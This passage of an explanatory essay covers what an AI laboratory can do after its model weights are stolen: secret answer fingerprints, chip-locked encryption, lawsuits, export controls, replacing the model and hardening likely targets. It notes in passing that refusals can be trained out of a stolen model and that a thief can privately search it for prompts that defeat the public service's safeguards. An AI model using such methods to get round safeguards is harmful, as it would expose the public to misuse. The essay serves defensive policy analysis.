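Even three matches would be roughly a one-in-a-million coincidence, if the answers are independent. A thief who wants to hide the model's origin therefore has to remove nearly all the marks without knowing what they are. The laboratory could also put a different set of marks into the copy at each data centre, so that it could tell from the matches where the thief got in.

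People can easily train refusals out of a model, so it isn't safe to assume that any trained behaviour is permanent. The odd answers do have the advantage of being secret, whereas a thief can see at once whether a model refuses a request.

Locking weights to hardware comes closest to making a stolen copy revocable. The laboratory encrypts the weights so that only particular chips, each with its own built-in key, can decrypt and run them. This works even if the laboratory never notices the theft of the encrypted file. If it learns that somebody has removed one of its machines, it can refuse to send that machine the keys for new models. Encryption does not protect weights that a thief copies in decrypted form.

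Legal action requires no technical preparation, although good logs and a fingerprint make a case easier to prove. Meta's notices show that legal action can work against a host that obeys the law. A laboratory could also ask a court to stop a company from selling access to a stolen model. A foreign intelligence service or an anonymous BitTorrent user is unlikely to comply, and a court case may take longer than the few months when the copy has most of its competitive value.

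Governments can try to deny a thief the computing power to run the model, for instance by restricting exports of advanced chips. This limits the scale at which a thief can use the copy more than it prevents use altogether. If the one-terabyte model can handle 50 tasks at once on twelve processors, a thief with twelve can run 50 hacking attempts at a time, while one with 12,000 can run 50,000. Restrictions may keep a thief from getting 12,000 processors but can hardly keep a thief from buying twelve.

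Compression further weakens the restrictions. At 1.15 bits per weight, the file shrinks to 144 gigabytes and would fit on two 100-gigabyte processors, if the software could run the model in that form and the thief accepted some loss of quality. The restrictions also weaken over time, because a given ability needs less and less hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics processors take a year or less to match the performance of the best models.

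Replacing the model restores the laboratory's lead, and the stolen copy falls further behind with each release. A thief can use the copy to search in private for prompts that get past the safeguards of the laboratory's public service, but some of these prompts will stop working if the laboratory switches its customers to a newly trained model. Models trained in similar ways may share weaknesses, however, so the laboratory would have to test the new model for the old one's known faults.

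Hardening the likely targets may help most against misuse, because it works no matter who holds the weights. Software companies can fix flaws, and hospitals and banks can install the fixes sooner. AISI notes that defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before others get the same abilities. Before releasing a new model, a laboratory could let selected software companies use it to search their own products for flaws, which would help even against a thief the laboratory never discovers.

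Like RSA, a laboratory that discovers a theft can give more specific warnings. It can tell others what the stolen model can do and which systems it would threaten first. But companies often learn late. Coviello cited a report by the telecommunications company Verizon, which found that an outsider had to tell the victim in 86% of the breaches it studied. The laboratory also has to be willing to admit the theft, and any delay in deciding whom to tell leaves the targets less of the time they need.
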